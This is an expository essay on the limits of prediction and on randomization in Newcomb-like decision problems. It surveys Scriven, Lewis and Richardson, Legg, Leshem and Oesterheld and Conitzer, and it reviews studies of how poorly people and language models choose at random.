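Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, applied the idea to people. In one example, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The refusal shows the driver that the agent expects another serious accident, so the driver may take more care and prove the agent wrong. Scriven adds that the driver could work out the forecast without the refusal if he knew everything the agent knows about him.

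### Scriven's theorem

Scriven's theorem is about a predictor, P, and a chooser, C. It has three conditions:

1. C chooses rationally among two or more options and is able to take any of them.
2. C wants to falsify whatever P predicts, and cares about this more than about which option he gets. Scriven calls such a person a contrapredictive.
3. C knows what information P has, and can work out what it implies about his choice before he has to make it.

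The second condition holds exactly when C values doing something unpredicted by more than the difference in value between his best and worst options. Suppose C values the left-hand door at 10 and the right-hand door at 7. If surprising P is worth 5 to him, he goes right whenever P predicts left (12 against 10) and left whenever P predicts right. If surprising P is worth only 2, he goes left even when P has predicted it (10 against 9), so P can predict him.

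Suppose P's information correctly implies that C will go left. P is rational, so P predicts left. C can work out this prediction (condition 3) and goes right (condition 2). The implied forecast is therefore false, which contradicts the supposition. Scriven concludes that P's information implies either a false forecast or none.

"Information" here includes skills and rules of thumb as well as facts. Scriven imagines a gadget that predicts C well during a trial period, though nobody knows how it works. Once the trial shows the gadget is reliable, C can use its readings too, and he does the opposite of what it predicts. "The instrument, because it works, now must fail," Scriven writes. A predictor with a skill nobody can explain can succeed only as long as C can't reproduce its results.

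An onlooker who knows P's forecast might still predict C, unless C wants to defeat the onlooker too. Scriven points out that the number of predictors C can falsify is at most one less than the number of options he has. If C has two doors to choose from and two predictors name different doors, one predictor will be right.

It was already well known that announcing a forecast can make it false, and the usual remedy is to keep the forecast secret. Scriven thought he had found a worse problem, a case in which nobody can make a true forecast in the first place: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

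### The Compatibility Premise

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson identify a gap in Scriven's proof. They observe that P's failure is interesting only if P is as good as a predictor could be. Otherwise Scriven has only described an inadequate predictor. P therefore needs perfect data, reliable calculation and enough calculation. Condition 3 gives the same things to C, whom they call the avoider. Both can have perfect data and calculate without error, but it may be impossible for both to calculate enough, because the amount each needs depends on how much the other does.

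As an invented example, suppose the predictor has to trace everything the avoider does, plus 1,000 steps of its own. The avoider has to repeat everything the predictor does, plus 200 steps to reverse the answer and act on it. Lewis and Richardson call these two rules requirement functions. Suppose also that the predictor has 10,000 steps available.

| Steps the avoider has | Steps the predictor needs | Steps the avoider needs | Result |
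|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6,000 | 10,200 | Only the predictor finishes, and its forecast is right |
| 9,500 | 10,500 | 10,200 | Neither finishes, and both have to guess |
| 20,000 | 21,000 | 10,200 | Only the avoider finishes, and it falsifies whatever the predictor guessed |

To finish, the predictor would need at least 1,000 more steps than the avoider, and the avoider would need at least 200 more than the predictor, so they can't both finish.

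Scriven's argument assumes that the predictor and the avoider can both have enough computation to finish their calculations. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise, and they see no reason to accept it. More efficient methods don't solve the problem. Suppose each side needed only 1,000 steps plus half of the other's total, so that both could finish with 2,000 steps each. The predictor would then have correctly calculated what the avoider does, and the avoider would have correctly calculated the forecast and done something else. These results contradict each other, so no pair of reliable methods can have those requirements when one side is trying to escape the other.

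Lewis and Richardson argue that a predictor can't defeat the avoider simply by reversing its forecast, because the avoider works out the final forecast, however many reversals come before it. Each reversal also adds to the steps that the avoider has to repeat.

Lewis and Richardson also consider an avoider with no limit on his calculation, who delays choosing until he has either worked out the prediction or established that the predictor can't finish. No predictor could beat him. But if an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor, and when the two meet, neither ever stops calculating. They allow that an avoider's limit may be as high as one likes, but they deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

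### Which comes first, the predictor or the avoider

Two claims are easy to confuse here:

- For every predictor, there is some avoider that escapes it.
- There is some avoider that escapes every predictor.

The first claim is like saying that for every number there is a larger one, while the second is like saying that some number is larger than all the others. Lewis and Richardson accept the first but argue that Scriven wanted the second, which doesn't follow without the Compatibility Premise. In the invented example, an avoider with 10,200 steps escapes a predictor with 10,000, but a predictor with 11,200 can predict that avoider.

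This rules out the idea that some agents are unpredictable in themselves, but it is less useful to a human trying to predict a superhuman agent. The objection to Newcomb's problem needs only the first claim, applied to whatever predictors are available. If the agent has far more computing power than any of them, knows their data and methods, and wants to avoid being predicted, then on Lewis and Richardson's account it will succeed. Their criticism therefore doesn't refute Kosoy's remark that a much more powerful agent could ensure its predictor is wrong.

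*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) proves a theorem about physical experiments that also starts with the predictor. For any deterministic predictor with a declared time limit, it constructs an experiment that runs the predictor on a description of the experiment itself, takes the first bit of the answer and outputs the opposite bit. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computer science, guarantees that a program can contain its own description. The experiment has to leave enough time for the predictor to finish, and it is certain to defeat only the predictor for which it was built.

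### How complex an avoider has to be

Capability can be measured by program length as well as by calculating time. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, the computer scientist Legg uses the length of the shortest program that can do the task. His predictors read an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each bit before seeing it. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg sets no limit on calculating time, provided the predictors always finish, and considers only sequences that some program can generate.

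For every predictor, there is a sequence of bits that it gets entirely wrong. The first bit is the opposite of the predictor's first guess. The predictor is then shown that bit and guesses the second, which is again set to the opposite of its guess. Every later bit is chosen the same way.

Suppose a predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie. The counts start tied, so it guesses 0 and an agent that does the opposite outputs 1. Now 1 is more common, so the predictor guesses 1 and the agent outputs 0, which restores the tie. Repeating these two steps produces 101010…, a simple pattern that this predictor gets wrong at every bit.

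Such a sequence never has to be much more complex than its predictor, because a program for it can consist of the predictor's program and a few lines that reverse the output. A predictor that randomizes its guesses still does no better, or hardly better, than a coin flip, because the sequence can be built from the bit that the predictor is less likely to guess at each step. An avoider therefore needs the predictor's program and the time to run it, but doesn't have to be cleverer than the predictor in any ordinary sense.

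Legg also shows that simple predictors can learn some sequences of any complexity. One example is a million random bits followed by 0s forever. No short program generates this sequence, but a predictor that always guesses 0 will make about half a million mistakes and then never make another. All the complexity is in the part where the predictor makes mistakes, so a better example is a long random string that repeats forever. A simple predictor that looks for repetition will learn this sequence, however complex the string is. Similarly, a person's mind may be far more complicated than his habits.

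Together, these ideas give a nearly precise version of the claim that a predictor must be as complex as its target. Suppose a predictor can learn *every* sequence up to some level of complexity. There is a sequence about as simple as the predictor that it can't learn. That sequence must be above the level, so the predictor's own complexity must be roughly at the level or above it. Legg proves that some predictors only slightly more complex than that level can learn all the sequences up to it.

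The requirement applies to a predictor that must predict all possible targets up to a given complexity. A predictor about as complex as a particular sequence can always predict it by running the program that generates it, and a much simpler predictor may also succeed. Newcomb's predictor has to forecast only the people or machines it meets.

Legg then brings calculating time back in. A sequence is quick if, from some point on, its program takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth bit. One short program can learn every quick sequence. After seeing n bits, it runs all programs up to n bits long, each for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, and predicts the next bit using the first one on its list whose output matches the bits seen so far. By the 50th bit this takes roughly 5 × 10³⁰ steps, so nobody will ever run it for long. Its existence still shows that a target can't escape prediction just by being complicated.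 To defeat this predictor forever, a sequence must take an enormous amount of calculation to produce, so calculating time matters here as it does in Lewis and Richardson's race.

### One sequence that defeats a whole class

Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, considers what happens when all the predictors are primitive recursive programs. Roughly, a program is primitive recursive if every loop in it has a limit fixed before the loop begins, so the program always stops. The limits can be extremely large, and the class includes almost any forecasting method that people use. Leshem mentions trained language models with fixed weights and bounded calculation as an example.

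He constructs what he calls a superpredictor, which consults more of these programs over time and gives more weight to those that have done well. On any sequence, its average error rate ends up no worse than that of any given program in the class.

The superpredictor can't belong to the class itself. If it did, the sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts is more likely would also be primitive recursive. Some program in the class would then predict that sequence perfectly, while the superpredictor kept making mistakes.

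Leshem's most striking result appears to reverse the order of the two claims about predictors and avoiders. He describes a single sequence on which *every* primitive recursive predictor's error rate approaches 50%. He lists the predictors that make definite guesses and builds the sequence in blocks. The tenth block, for example, has 1,000 bits, chosen so that each of the first ten predictors on the list gets between 400 and 600 of them wrong. Nearly any random block would meet this condition, so a search for one always succeeds. Later blocks are longer, cover more predictors and keep each one's error rate closer to half. The blocks eventually cover every predictor on the list, and Leshem shows that predictors that forecast probabilities do no better.

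So one avoider can escape every predictor in a very large class by being outside that class. Its sequence is computable, and a program that carries out Leshem's construction predicts it without error. The superpredictor's error rate also eventually falls to zero if it adds its component programs in a suitable order. For the wider class of all computable predictors, Leshem proves that each one does badly on some computable sequence that another predictor in the class gets entirely right.

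These theorems describe long-run performance, so they are little help in predicting a single choice, and Newcomb's predictor may meet a given target only once. Leshem's guarantee, for example, allows the superpredictor 500,500 more errors than program number 1,000 on its list, plus a further number that grows with the length of the sequence.

### When the predictor has to announce its forecast

An agent that is told the prediction can do the opposite without calculating anything. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes a red light when given the prediction "green" and a green light when given the prediction "red". A hobbyist could build one, and it would defeat even a predictor with unlimited knowledge and computing power, as long as the predictor had to enter its prediction before the light flashed.

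*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) expresses the difficulty as an equation. Let P be the forecast and A the action, each either 0 or 1. A correct forecast requires P = A, but the agent does the opposite of the forecast, so A = not-P. The predictor therefore has to solve P = not-P, which has no solution.

They add that the box's behaviour is still fully determined. If the predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find a solution, the box will then output 1. Everyone can foresee this, including the predictor, but if the predictor printed 1, the box would output 0. They think this shows a mistake in Scriven's conclusion, because the available information does imply what the avoider will do, even though the predictor can't give that answer without making it false.

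Rummens and Cuypers therefore distinguish an embedded predictor, whose forecast is a physical event in the same world as the target, from an external one, which observes that world from outside without affecting it. An external predictor could foresee everything in a deterministic universe, including the embedded predictor's failure. All real predictors are embedded, but often their effect on the target is too small to matter. An astronomer, for example, can safely ignore the gravitational pull that her calculations exert on Jupiter.

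Rummens and Cuypers also reject Lewis and Richardson's emphasis on calculation. They argue that the predictor's speed doesn't matter if the forecast is due at a set time and the avoider sees it before acting. That is right about announced forecasts, but Lewis and Richardson were discussing an avoider who has to work the forecast out. When both sides have limited speed, Rummens and Cuypers make the predictor fail by assuming a faster avoider. This amounts to claiming that for every predictor there is some avoider who can defeat it, which Lewis and Richardson had already accepted. Ismael distinguishes the two situations, noting that speed matters in Scriven's version but not when the predictor has to reveal its forecast.

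Victor Gijsbers thinks that a target able to carry out the procedure that produces a forecast can do the opposite, whether or not anyone announces the forecast. Takács describes his argument in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. It rests on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict its own behavior, then ran forever if the answer was "stops" and stopped if the answer was "runs forever". Gijsbers holds that the paradox of predictability has the same structure, so even a disembodied predictor would fail if it used a procedure that the target could carry out.

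This is a good reason to think that announcing a forecast isn't essential, as Scriven had already argued. But it doesn't show who wins when time is short. Turing's programs can run for as long as they need, whereas a target in Newcomb's problem has to choose at some point, and it may not have finished repeating the predictor's procedure by then. Turing's proof also rules out only a method that works for every program, which is the same limit that Rice's theorem has.

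Most of these philosophers want to know whether a deterministic universe could contain a perfect predictor. Ismael argues that it couldn't, because a predictor inside the universe can never be sure that it has all the facts, however many it collects. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), prefers an explanation based on what laws of nature are. Newcomb's problem doesn't require perfect prediction, so it doesn't depend on whether a perfect predictor is possible. More relevant here, Dorst points out in a note that a perfect predictor and a working red-and-green box can coexist, provided that nobody feeds the predictor's forecast into the box.

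### Forecasts that make themselves true

Announcing a forecast doesn't always spoil it. Rummens and Cuypers contrast the avoider with a "fatalist" who does whatever the forecast says. For him the equation becomes P = P, which any forecast satisfies. They consider this case exceptional and expect that the equation will generally have no solution when the forecast affects the target.

Counting the possibilities suggests otherwise, at least when there are two options. A target can respond to an announced forecast in four ways:

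| The target's response | Forecasts that would come true |
|---|---|
| One-boxes whatever the forecast | One-boxing |
| Two-boxes whatever the forecast | Two-boxing |
| Does what the predictor forecast | Either |
| Does the opposite | Neither |

Only the case in the last row defeats the predictor. In the first two rows, the forecast doesn't affect the target. In the third it does, but the problem still has a solution. Takács argues that a person who reads a forecast of his own decision has changed his brain by reading it, so the forecast may already be out of date. But the forecast may still be correct, since someone who reads that he will eat lunch tomorrow will probably still eat lunch.

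If the predictor forecasts a probability and C's response changes smoothly with the forecast, P can always announce at least one figure that will be correct. Scriven claims that C can falsify statistical forecasts just as easily, because if P predicts that C will pick from the first half of the options r% of the time, C can do so (100 − r)% of the time. But under this rule, a forecast of 50% comes true. To falsify every such forecast, C needs a rule with a sudden jump, such as always picking from the first half if P says 50% or less and never doing so if P says more.

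In the third row of the table, the predictor has a different kind of power. Ismael imagines asking an oracle what answer it is about to display. Whatever it displays will be correct, so it can choose its answer freely. A predictor who announces forecasts to a compliant target is in a similar position. Suppose Newcomb's predictor fills the boxes and tells the target which choice it expects, knowing that the target will go along with it. The target leaves with $1,000,000 if the predictor announces one-boxing and $1,000 if it announces two-boxing, and the prediction is correct either way. A predictor paying with its own money has an obvious reason to announce two-boxing.

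A long record of correct announcements is weak evidence of insight, since the predictor may have been choosing what people did by choosing what to announce. Public predictions can have a milder form of this effect. Scriven's example is a president who says there will be a depression, and Ismael mentions published election forecasts, which affect who turns out to vote.

The target can limit this power by changing how it responds. If it one-boxes no matter what the predictor announces, the only accurate forecast is one-boxing, and a predictor trying to be accurate has to put the million in the box. A capable target that knows the predictor is choosing among self-consistent forecasts would have good reason to respond this way.

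### Secret forecasts and targets that only want the money

Newcomb's predictor does not reveal its forecast, so the red-and-green box poses no problem for it. To do the opposite of the forecast, a target would have to know the predictor's data and method and have enough computing power to repeat its calculation before choosing. Scriven himself notes that an avoider who is wrong about what the predictor knows may still be predictable. A predictor with a brain scan that the target has never seen might therefore succeed even if the target has much more computing power.

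The target would also have to want to avoid being predicted. Scriven agrees that his theorem doesn't apply to people who lack this wish, and he says that compulsive people and rationally benevolent ones can be predictable even when they know the prediction. The wish is common enough in some settings, and he lists cards, business, love and war, where being predicted often means losing. If 3% of a predictor's targets successfully avoided prediction and it was right about everyone else, it would still be right 97% of the time.

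In Newcomb's problem, a target that cares only about money has a motive to falsify a forecast of one-boxing, because taking both boxes would then yield $1,000 more than going along with the forecast. It has no motive to falsify a forecast of two-boxing, because that would mean taking only the empty box and giving up $1,000. To count as an avoider in Scriven's sense, the target would have to value being unpredictable at more than $1,000.

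Such an avoider might do very badly. Suppose that when the predictor can't finish its calculation, it assumes the target will take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty. The avoider has more computing power and works this out, so it takes only the opaque box, which proves the predictor wrong but leaves the avoider with nothing. A target that wanted only money could work out the same thing and would take both boxes.

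## Agents that choose at random

A target can toss a coin without knowing the forecast, which it would need to know to do the opposite. Even a very simple agent can therefore choose this way.

If an agent picks each of n options with equal probability, and the predictor can't foresee the outcome, any guess has a 1/n chance of being right. Scriven compared this with the method in his theorem, in which the agent works out the forecast and defies it. If the agent places a value of u on doing something unpredicted, defying the forecast gains u every time, and randomizing gains it all but 1/n of the time. Outwitting the predictor is therefore worth only u/n more on average. If u is 10, the difference is 5 with two options and 1 with ten.

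In this comparison, the options are otherwise equally good. If they aren't, someone who tosses a coin will sometimes end up with the worse one. For example, someone who values the left-hand door at 10 and the right-hand door at 7 loses 1.5 on average by tossing a fair coin instead of always going left.

A plan to choose at random with fixed probabilities, equal or not, is called a mixed strategy. A commenter on a blog by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that, because of quantum randomness, even an exact copy of a person might choose differently. Aaronson replied in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* that the predictor only has to calculate the probability of each choice. Whether the probabilities are enough depends on how the predictor uses them.

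### Newcomb's problem with a coin

Suppose the target one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor knows p but can't foresee which choice the target will make. The table gives the target's average payoff under three policies for filling the opaque box.

| What the predictor does | p = 1 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the box empty for anyone who randomizes | $1,000,000 | $200 | $500 | $1,000 |
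| Fills the box with probability p | $1,000,000 | $800,200 | $500,500 | $1,000 |
| Fills the box if p is at least 1/2 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,200 | $1,000,500 | $1,000 |

Nozick chose the harshest policy, under which anyone who randomizes finds the opaque box empty, so randomizing is worse than either definite choice. Neal considers this restriction unmotivated, and about as odd as leaving the box empty for anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* objects that the rule makes the payoff depend on how the agent chooses as well as on what it chooses. It suggests supposing instead that the predictor can also foresee coin tosses, so that an agent's choice is predictable even if it tosses a coin.

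Neal attributes to Aaronson the policy of filling the box with probability p when the agent one-boxes with probability p. The agent's average payoff is then $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p), so each extra percentage point of one-boxing is worth $9,990. EDT recommends always one-boxing, and CDT recommends never doing so. An agent that decides by flipping a fair coin is as unpredictable as it can be and reduces the predictor's accuracy to 50%, but it averages $499,500 less than an agent that always one-boxes.

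The third policy rewards randomizing. Neal mentions the idea of counting a forecast of one-boxing as correct whenever p is at least 1/2. If the predictor also fills the box on that basis, the target does best with p at exactly 1/2, which yields $1,000,500 on average. But at p = 0.499 the box is empty and the average payoff is $501. The extra $500 over always one-boxing isn't worth even a 0.1% chance that the predictor will slightly underestimate p, so a sensible target would keep p well above 1/2.

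Neal gives an example in which agents choose at random and a predictor's record doesn't show what its forecast means to the target. Half of the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly, and predicts one-boxing for everyone in the first group and two-boxing for everyone in the second. It is right about 80% of the people who one-box and 80% of those who two-box, so to an outsider this looks like an ordinary Newcomb problem.

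A participant who has decided to one-box with probability 0.8 can deduce that the million is in the box. The forecast is right if her randomizer picks one-boxing and wrong if it picks two-boxing, but the money is there either way, so she learns nothing about the box from the result. The predictor put the money there because it correctly foresaw that she would choose 0.8 rather than 0.2.

Neal also finds a case in which randomizing slightly raises the average payoff. The predictor runs three imperfect simulations of the target's thinking and predicts the majority choice. The target can't tell whether it is the real one or a simulation, and it wants the real one to do well. Suppose the real target and the simulated ones each two-box with a small probability e. The real target gains $1,000e on average from the transparent box. The opaque box is empty only if at least two simulations two-box,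 which has a probability of about 3e² and lowers the average payoff by about $3,000,000e². The average payoff is highest, at about $1,000,000.08, when e is about 1/6,000.

Neal concedes that eight cents may seem underwhelming, but he thinks it is enough to refute the idea that the real and simulated targets must be treated as one person who always makes the same choice.

More simulations would make randomizing more profitable. With only one, the predictor fills the box with probability p, so the target should always one-box. With very many, the majority shows almost exactly whether p is above 1/2. Against 1,001 simulations, a target could one-box 60% of the time and still expect about $1,000,400. The predictor would nearly always put the million in the box, though its prediction would be wrong about 40% of the time.

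### Problems in which being predicted hurts

In Newcomb's problem, the target wants the predictor to expect one-boxing. Randomizing is more valuable when any correct forecast harms the target.

Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory in the 1970s, is the best-known example. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already decided to go wherever he predicts the man will be. If the prediction is reliable, any settled plan is fatal. Following CDT doesn't settle his choice, because the surer he becomes that he will stay, the better Aleppo looks.

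Flipping a coin gives the man an even chance of surviving. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, describes a version in which Death knows the probabilities with which the man chooses and picks a city at random with the same probabilities. If the man flees with probability p, he survives with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 0 if he is certain to stay or certain to flee, 42% if p is 0.7, and 50% if p is 1/2, which is the best he can do. Death treats probabilities the same way as Aaronson's predictor in Newcomb's problem, where flipping a coin would cost the agent about half a million dollars.

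*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a problem called the Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so a box the buyer takes contains money only 25% of the time and is worth 75 cents on average, less than the $1 he pays.

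EDT advises him to buy nothing. CDT advises him to buy, by the following argument:

1. The seller predicted that he would take at most one box, so at least one box contains $3.
2. The probabilities that he assigns to money in each box therefore add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 1/2.
3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, and it costs $1.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's extension, the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. This guarantees him a loss, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

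Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the seller can profit with any accuracy above 50% if she adjusts the prize, so a defender of CDT can't just reply that nobody can predict the buyer very well. For example, a seller who is right 55% of the time can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. CDT still recommends buying, since one of the boxes seems worth at least $1.05, but on average the seller pays out only 94.5 cents for each dollar she takes in.

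The buyer can avoid the expected loss by tossing a fair coin to choose a box. The seller is then right only half the time, and in the original version the buyer makes 50 cents on average. But CDT doesn't require him to toss the coin. Under CDT, the coin at best ties with one of the boxes, so a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically still follows CDT and keeps losing money.

The seller can also punish coin tossing. Oesterheld and Conitzer suppose that she empties both boxes if she sees the buyer use a coin. Randomizing now causes him to lose money, so CDT advises against it, and he goes back to making predictable purchases. They argue that detecting randomization should be no harder than predicting a deliberate choice. This seems right if the buyer is a person who takes out a coin, but it is less clear if the buyer is a program whose code the seller has never seen.

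*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) reduces the problem to two options. The safe option pays 1/2. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the safe option when run on this problem, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent is deterministic, knows every logical fact and always takes the better option. It is then in the position of an avoider that is also its own predictor. If it knows it will choose the safe option, the risky option is worth 1, so it chooses the risky one. If it knows it will choose the risky option, that option is worth 0, so it chooses the safe one. Both cases contradict the agent's own prediction, so no such agent can exist.

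The proposed solution is an agent that learns over many rounds and can be wrong about itself. It tests hypotheses about what to do and stops trusting those that predict higher rewards than it gets by following them. It ends up choosing the safe option and earning 1/2 in nearly every round, without needing to randomize.

### What learning agents settle on

Philosophers call a decision ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent takes into account having made it. Bell and colleagues apply this idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. They study value-based programs, which keep a running estimate of each action's reward and come to favour the action with the highest estimate. A program's policy is the probability it gives to each action. A policy is ratifiable if every action the program might take under it is a best action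 for an agent with that policy.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability that the agent one-boxes. Always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy, meaning the only one that is still best given that the agent follows it. An agent that one-boxes 90% of the time earns 9 on average when it one-boxes and 14 when it two-boxes. It learns that two-boxing earns more and does it more often, so the predictor fills the opaque box less often. When the agent one-boxes only 10% of the time, the averages have fallen to 1 and 6, but two-boxing still earns 5 more. An agent that always two-boxes earns 5 a round, while one that always one-boxes earns 10.

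Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one. The proof assumes that the agent's estimates become accurate and that the agent eventually almost always takes an action with the highest estimate. An agent that stops trying alternatives might never discover that two-boxing pays more, so it could keep one-boxing.

In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is the fair coin, and some learning programs can't reach it. One common design takes the action that currently looks best and explores the others with a small probability, so it always strongly favours one city and never settles on an even mixture. Changing which city it favours over time doesn't help if Death can read its current policy. Other designs make an action's probability rise smoothly with its estimated reward, and some of these learn to mix evenly in rock-paper-scissors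 against an opponent who knows their policy. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which a program of this kind never settles either.

A ratifiable mixture may not be the most profitable one. Suppose that in the two-option version of the Adversarial Offer, the agent can randomize and the separate run of its program uses its own random numbers. The only ratifiable policy is to take the risk half the time, which makes the two options equally good. This policy earns 0.5 on average, while taking the risk only a quarter of the time earns 0.5625. Similarly, Oesterheld and colleagues do not require rational agents to randomize, because they argue that an agent trying to minimize regret may have to accept lower rewards.

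### How well people and language models randomize

All these calculations assume that the predictor can't foresee the outcome of the randomizing. Scriven recommended a quantum device, whose results he took to be unpredictable even in principle. He also thought it was fairly easy to invent a mental procedure "no more predictable than a roulette wheel".

A predictor could foresee the results of some methods that surprise the person using them. Neal suggests one-boxing if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. You probably don't know whether they do until you add them up, but a predictor who knows your number and guesses your method can do the same sum in advance. Computers usually rely on pseudo-random numbers, which a program calculates from a starting value called a seed. These numbers can look random, but anyone with the program and the seed can reproduce them.

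Psychologists have found that people are poor at making up random sequences. *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences* (Angelike and Musch, 2024) describes a consensus that systematic patterns make people's decisions predictable. According to *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation*, people tend to avoid repeating a number immediately and to reuse particular pairs. They also misjudge what randomness looks like. A fair coin switches between heads and tails half the time, but *The role of the working memory storage component* reports that people consider sequences more random if they switch 60–70% of the time. Against someone who produced such a sequence, a predictor could be right 60–70% of the time by always guessing a switch.

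People may fail to choose at random partly because of how they come up with examples. *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum* (Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2024) argues that the mind draws samples by moving in small steps from one to the next. The paper found the same departures from randomness when people sampled from uneven distributions or ones they had only just learned, which counts against the older explanation that people are struggling to suppress habits.

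Exploiting these patterns takes little intelligence. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018) describes a coin-matching game in which people enter 0s and 1s while a program tries to guess the next one. The program looks at no more than the last three entries and predicts whatever the player has most often entered after them. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played people about 2.2 million times by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

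Programs like these need a history of the player's choices, which Newcomb's predictor may not have. A person who wants to be unpredictable can also toss a coin instead of relying on mental methods.

Language models can be much worse than people at choosing at random, even on a single choice. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked 200 times for a random number from 1 to 10 answered 7 in 97% of cases. It chose 42 in 78% of picks from 1 to 100, and heads in 85% of coin tosses. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 about half the time. A predictor that knew only these figures could guess the model's coin tosses with 85% accuracy by always guessing heads.

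Many language models are poor at choosing at random, but how poor varies with the model, the task and the language of the prompt. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each, and 10 of the models failed on every distribution. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models' coin tosses were close to uniform in one language and far from it in another. Most models in that study produced nearly uniform PINs, but Claude 4.6 kept repeating the same one.

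In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured how much an attacker could gain when a model fails to choose at random. They asked models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, and told them to choose each with equal probability. An attacker would succeed 75% of the time against a guard who did this. Each of the three Gemini models they tested almost never inspected at least one server, so an attacker who noticed this would succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time.

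Language models seem to have trouble choosing at random even when they know the right probabilities. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models playing games derived the correct mixed strategy but couldn't carry it out. The later stages of training may be partly responsible. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit, the most likely digit had a probability of about 66% in one model trained to reason and 69% in another. In the versions without that training, no digit had more than 14%. Adjusting the settings that control how much a model's output varies didn't solve the problem.

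Randomness from outside the model does help. Gu and colleagues found that strong models could turn a supplied random number into a choice with roughly the right probabilities, at least for simple distributions. The models could also work through a simple pseudo-random generator step by step if given its code and a seed, though this took far too much computation to do repeatedly. The target would have to keep the number or seed secret, because a predictor with access to it could repeat the steps and reach the same choice.

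## How accurate a prediction must be to matter

A target that randomizes, defies the forecast or thinks further ahead than its predictor makes the predictor less accurate. This may not remove the puzzle, because under EDT the puzzle requires very little accuracy.

### The threshold under EDT

Call the chance that the opaque box is full q₁ if the target one-boxes and q₂ if it two-boxes. At the usual stakes, the target can expect:

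- q₁ × $1,000,000 from one-boxing
- q₂ × $1,000,000 + $1,000 from two-boxing

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff if q₁ − q₂ is more than 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001. This difference, the dependence of the prediction on the choice, is how much more likely the predictor is to forecast one-boxing if the target one-boxes than if it two-boxes. With other prizes, EDT recommends one-boxing when the dependence is greater than the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

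Suppose the predictor has the same accuracy, R, for both choices. Then q₁ is R and q₂ is 1 − R, so the dependence is 2R − 1. EDT recommends one-boxing if R is greater than (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger.

| Money in the transparent box, with up to $1,000,000 in the other | Dependence must exceed | Accuracy on each choice must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.001 | 50.05% |
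| $100,000 | 0.1 | 55% |
| $800,000 | 0.8 | 90% |
| $900,000 | 0.9 | 95% |

A predictor doesn't have to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis (1979) showed that only the average of the two accuracies matters. He derived the same threshold of 0.5005 for this average and called it "not a very high standard". For example, a predictor might be right about 99% of two-boxers and only 2% of one-boxers. The opaque box is then nearly always empty, but one-boxers average $20,000 and two-boxers $11,000, so EDT still recommends one-boxing.

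Lewis concluded that even a poor replica of the target could serve as the predictor, including another person in the same position. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two people can each take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1 million only if the other leaves the $1,000. Neither has to be clever enough to predict the other, or even try to. If I think you are 51% likely to leave yours if I leave mine, and 49% likely if I take mine, the dependence is 0.02, or 20 times what EDT requires.

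The threshold also depends on what the money is worth to the target. If a million dollars is only 100 times as valuable to someone as a thousand, the required accuracy rises to 50.5%. Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's comments on readers' letters. One reader, the political scientist William Riker, suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree because they value money differently. Nozick replied that two people could make all the same choices between ordinary gambles and still disagree about the boxes.

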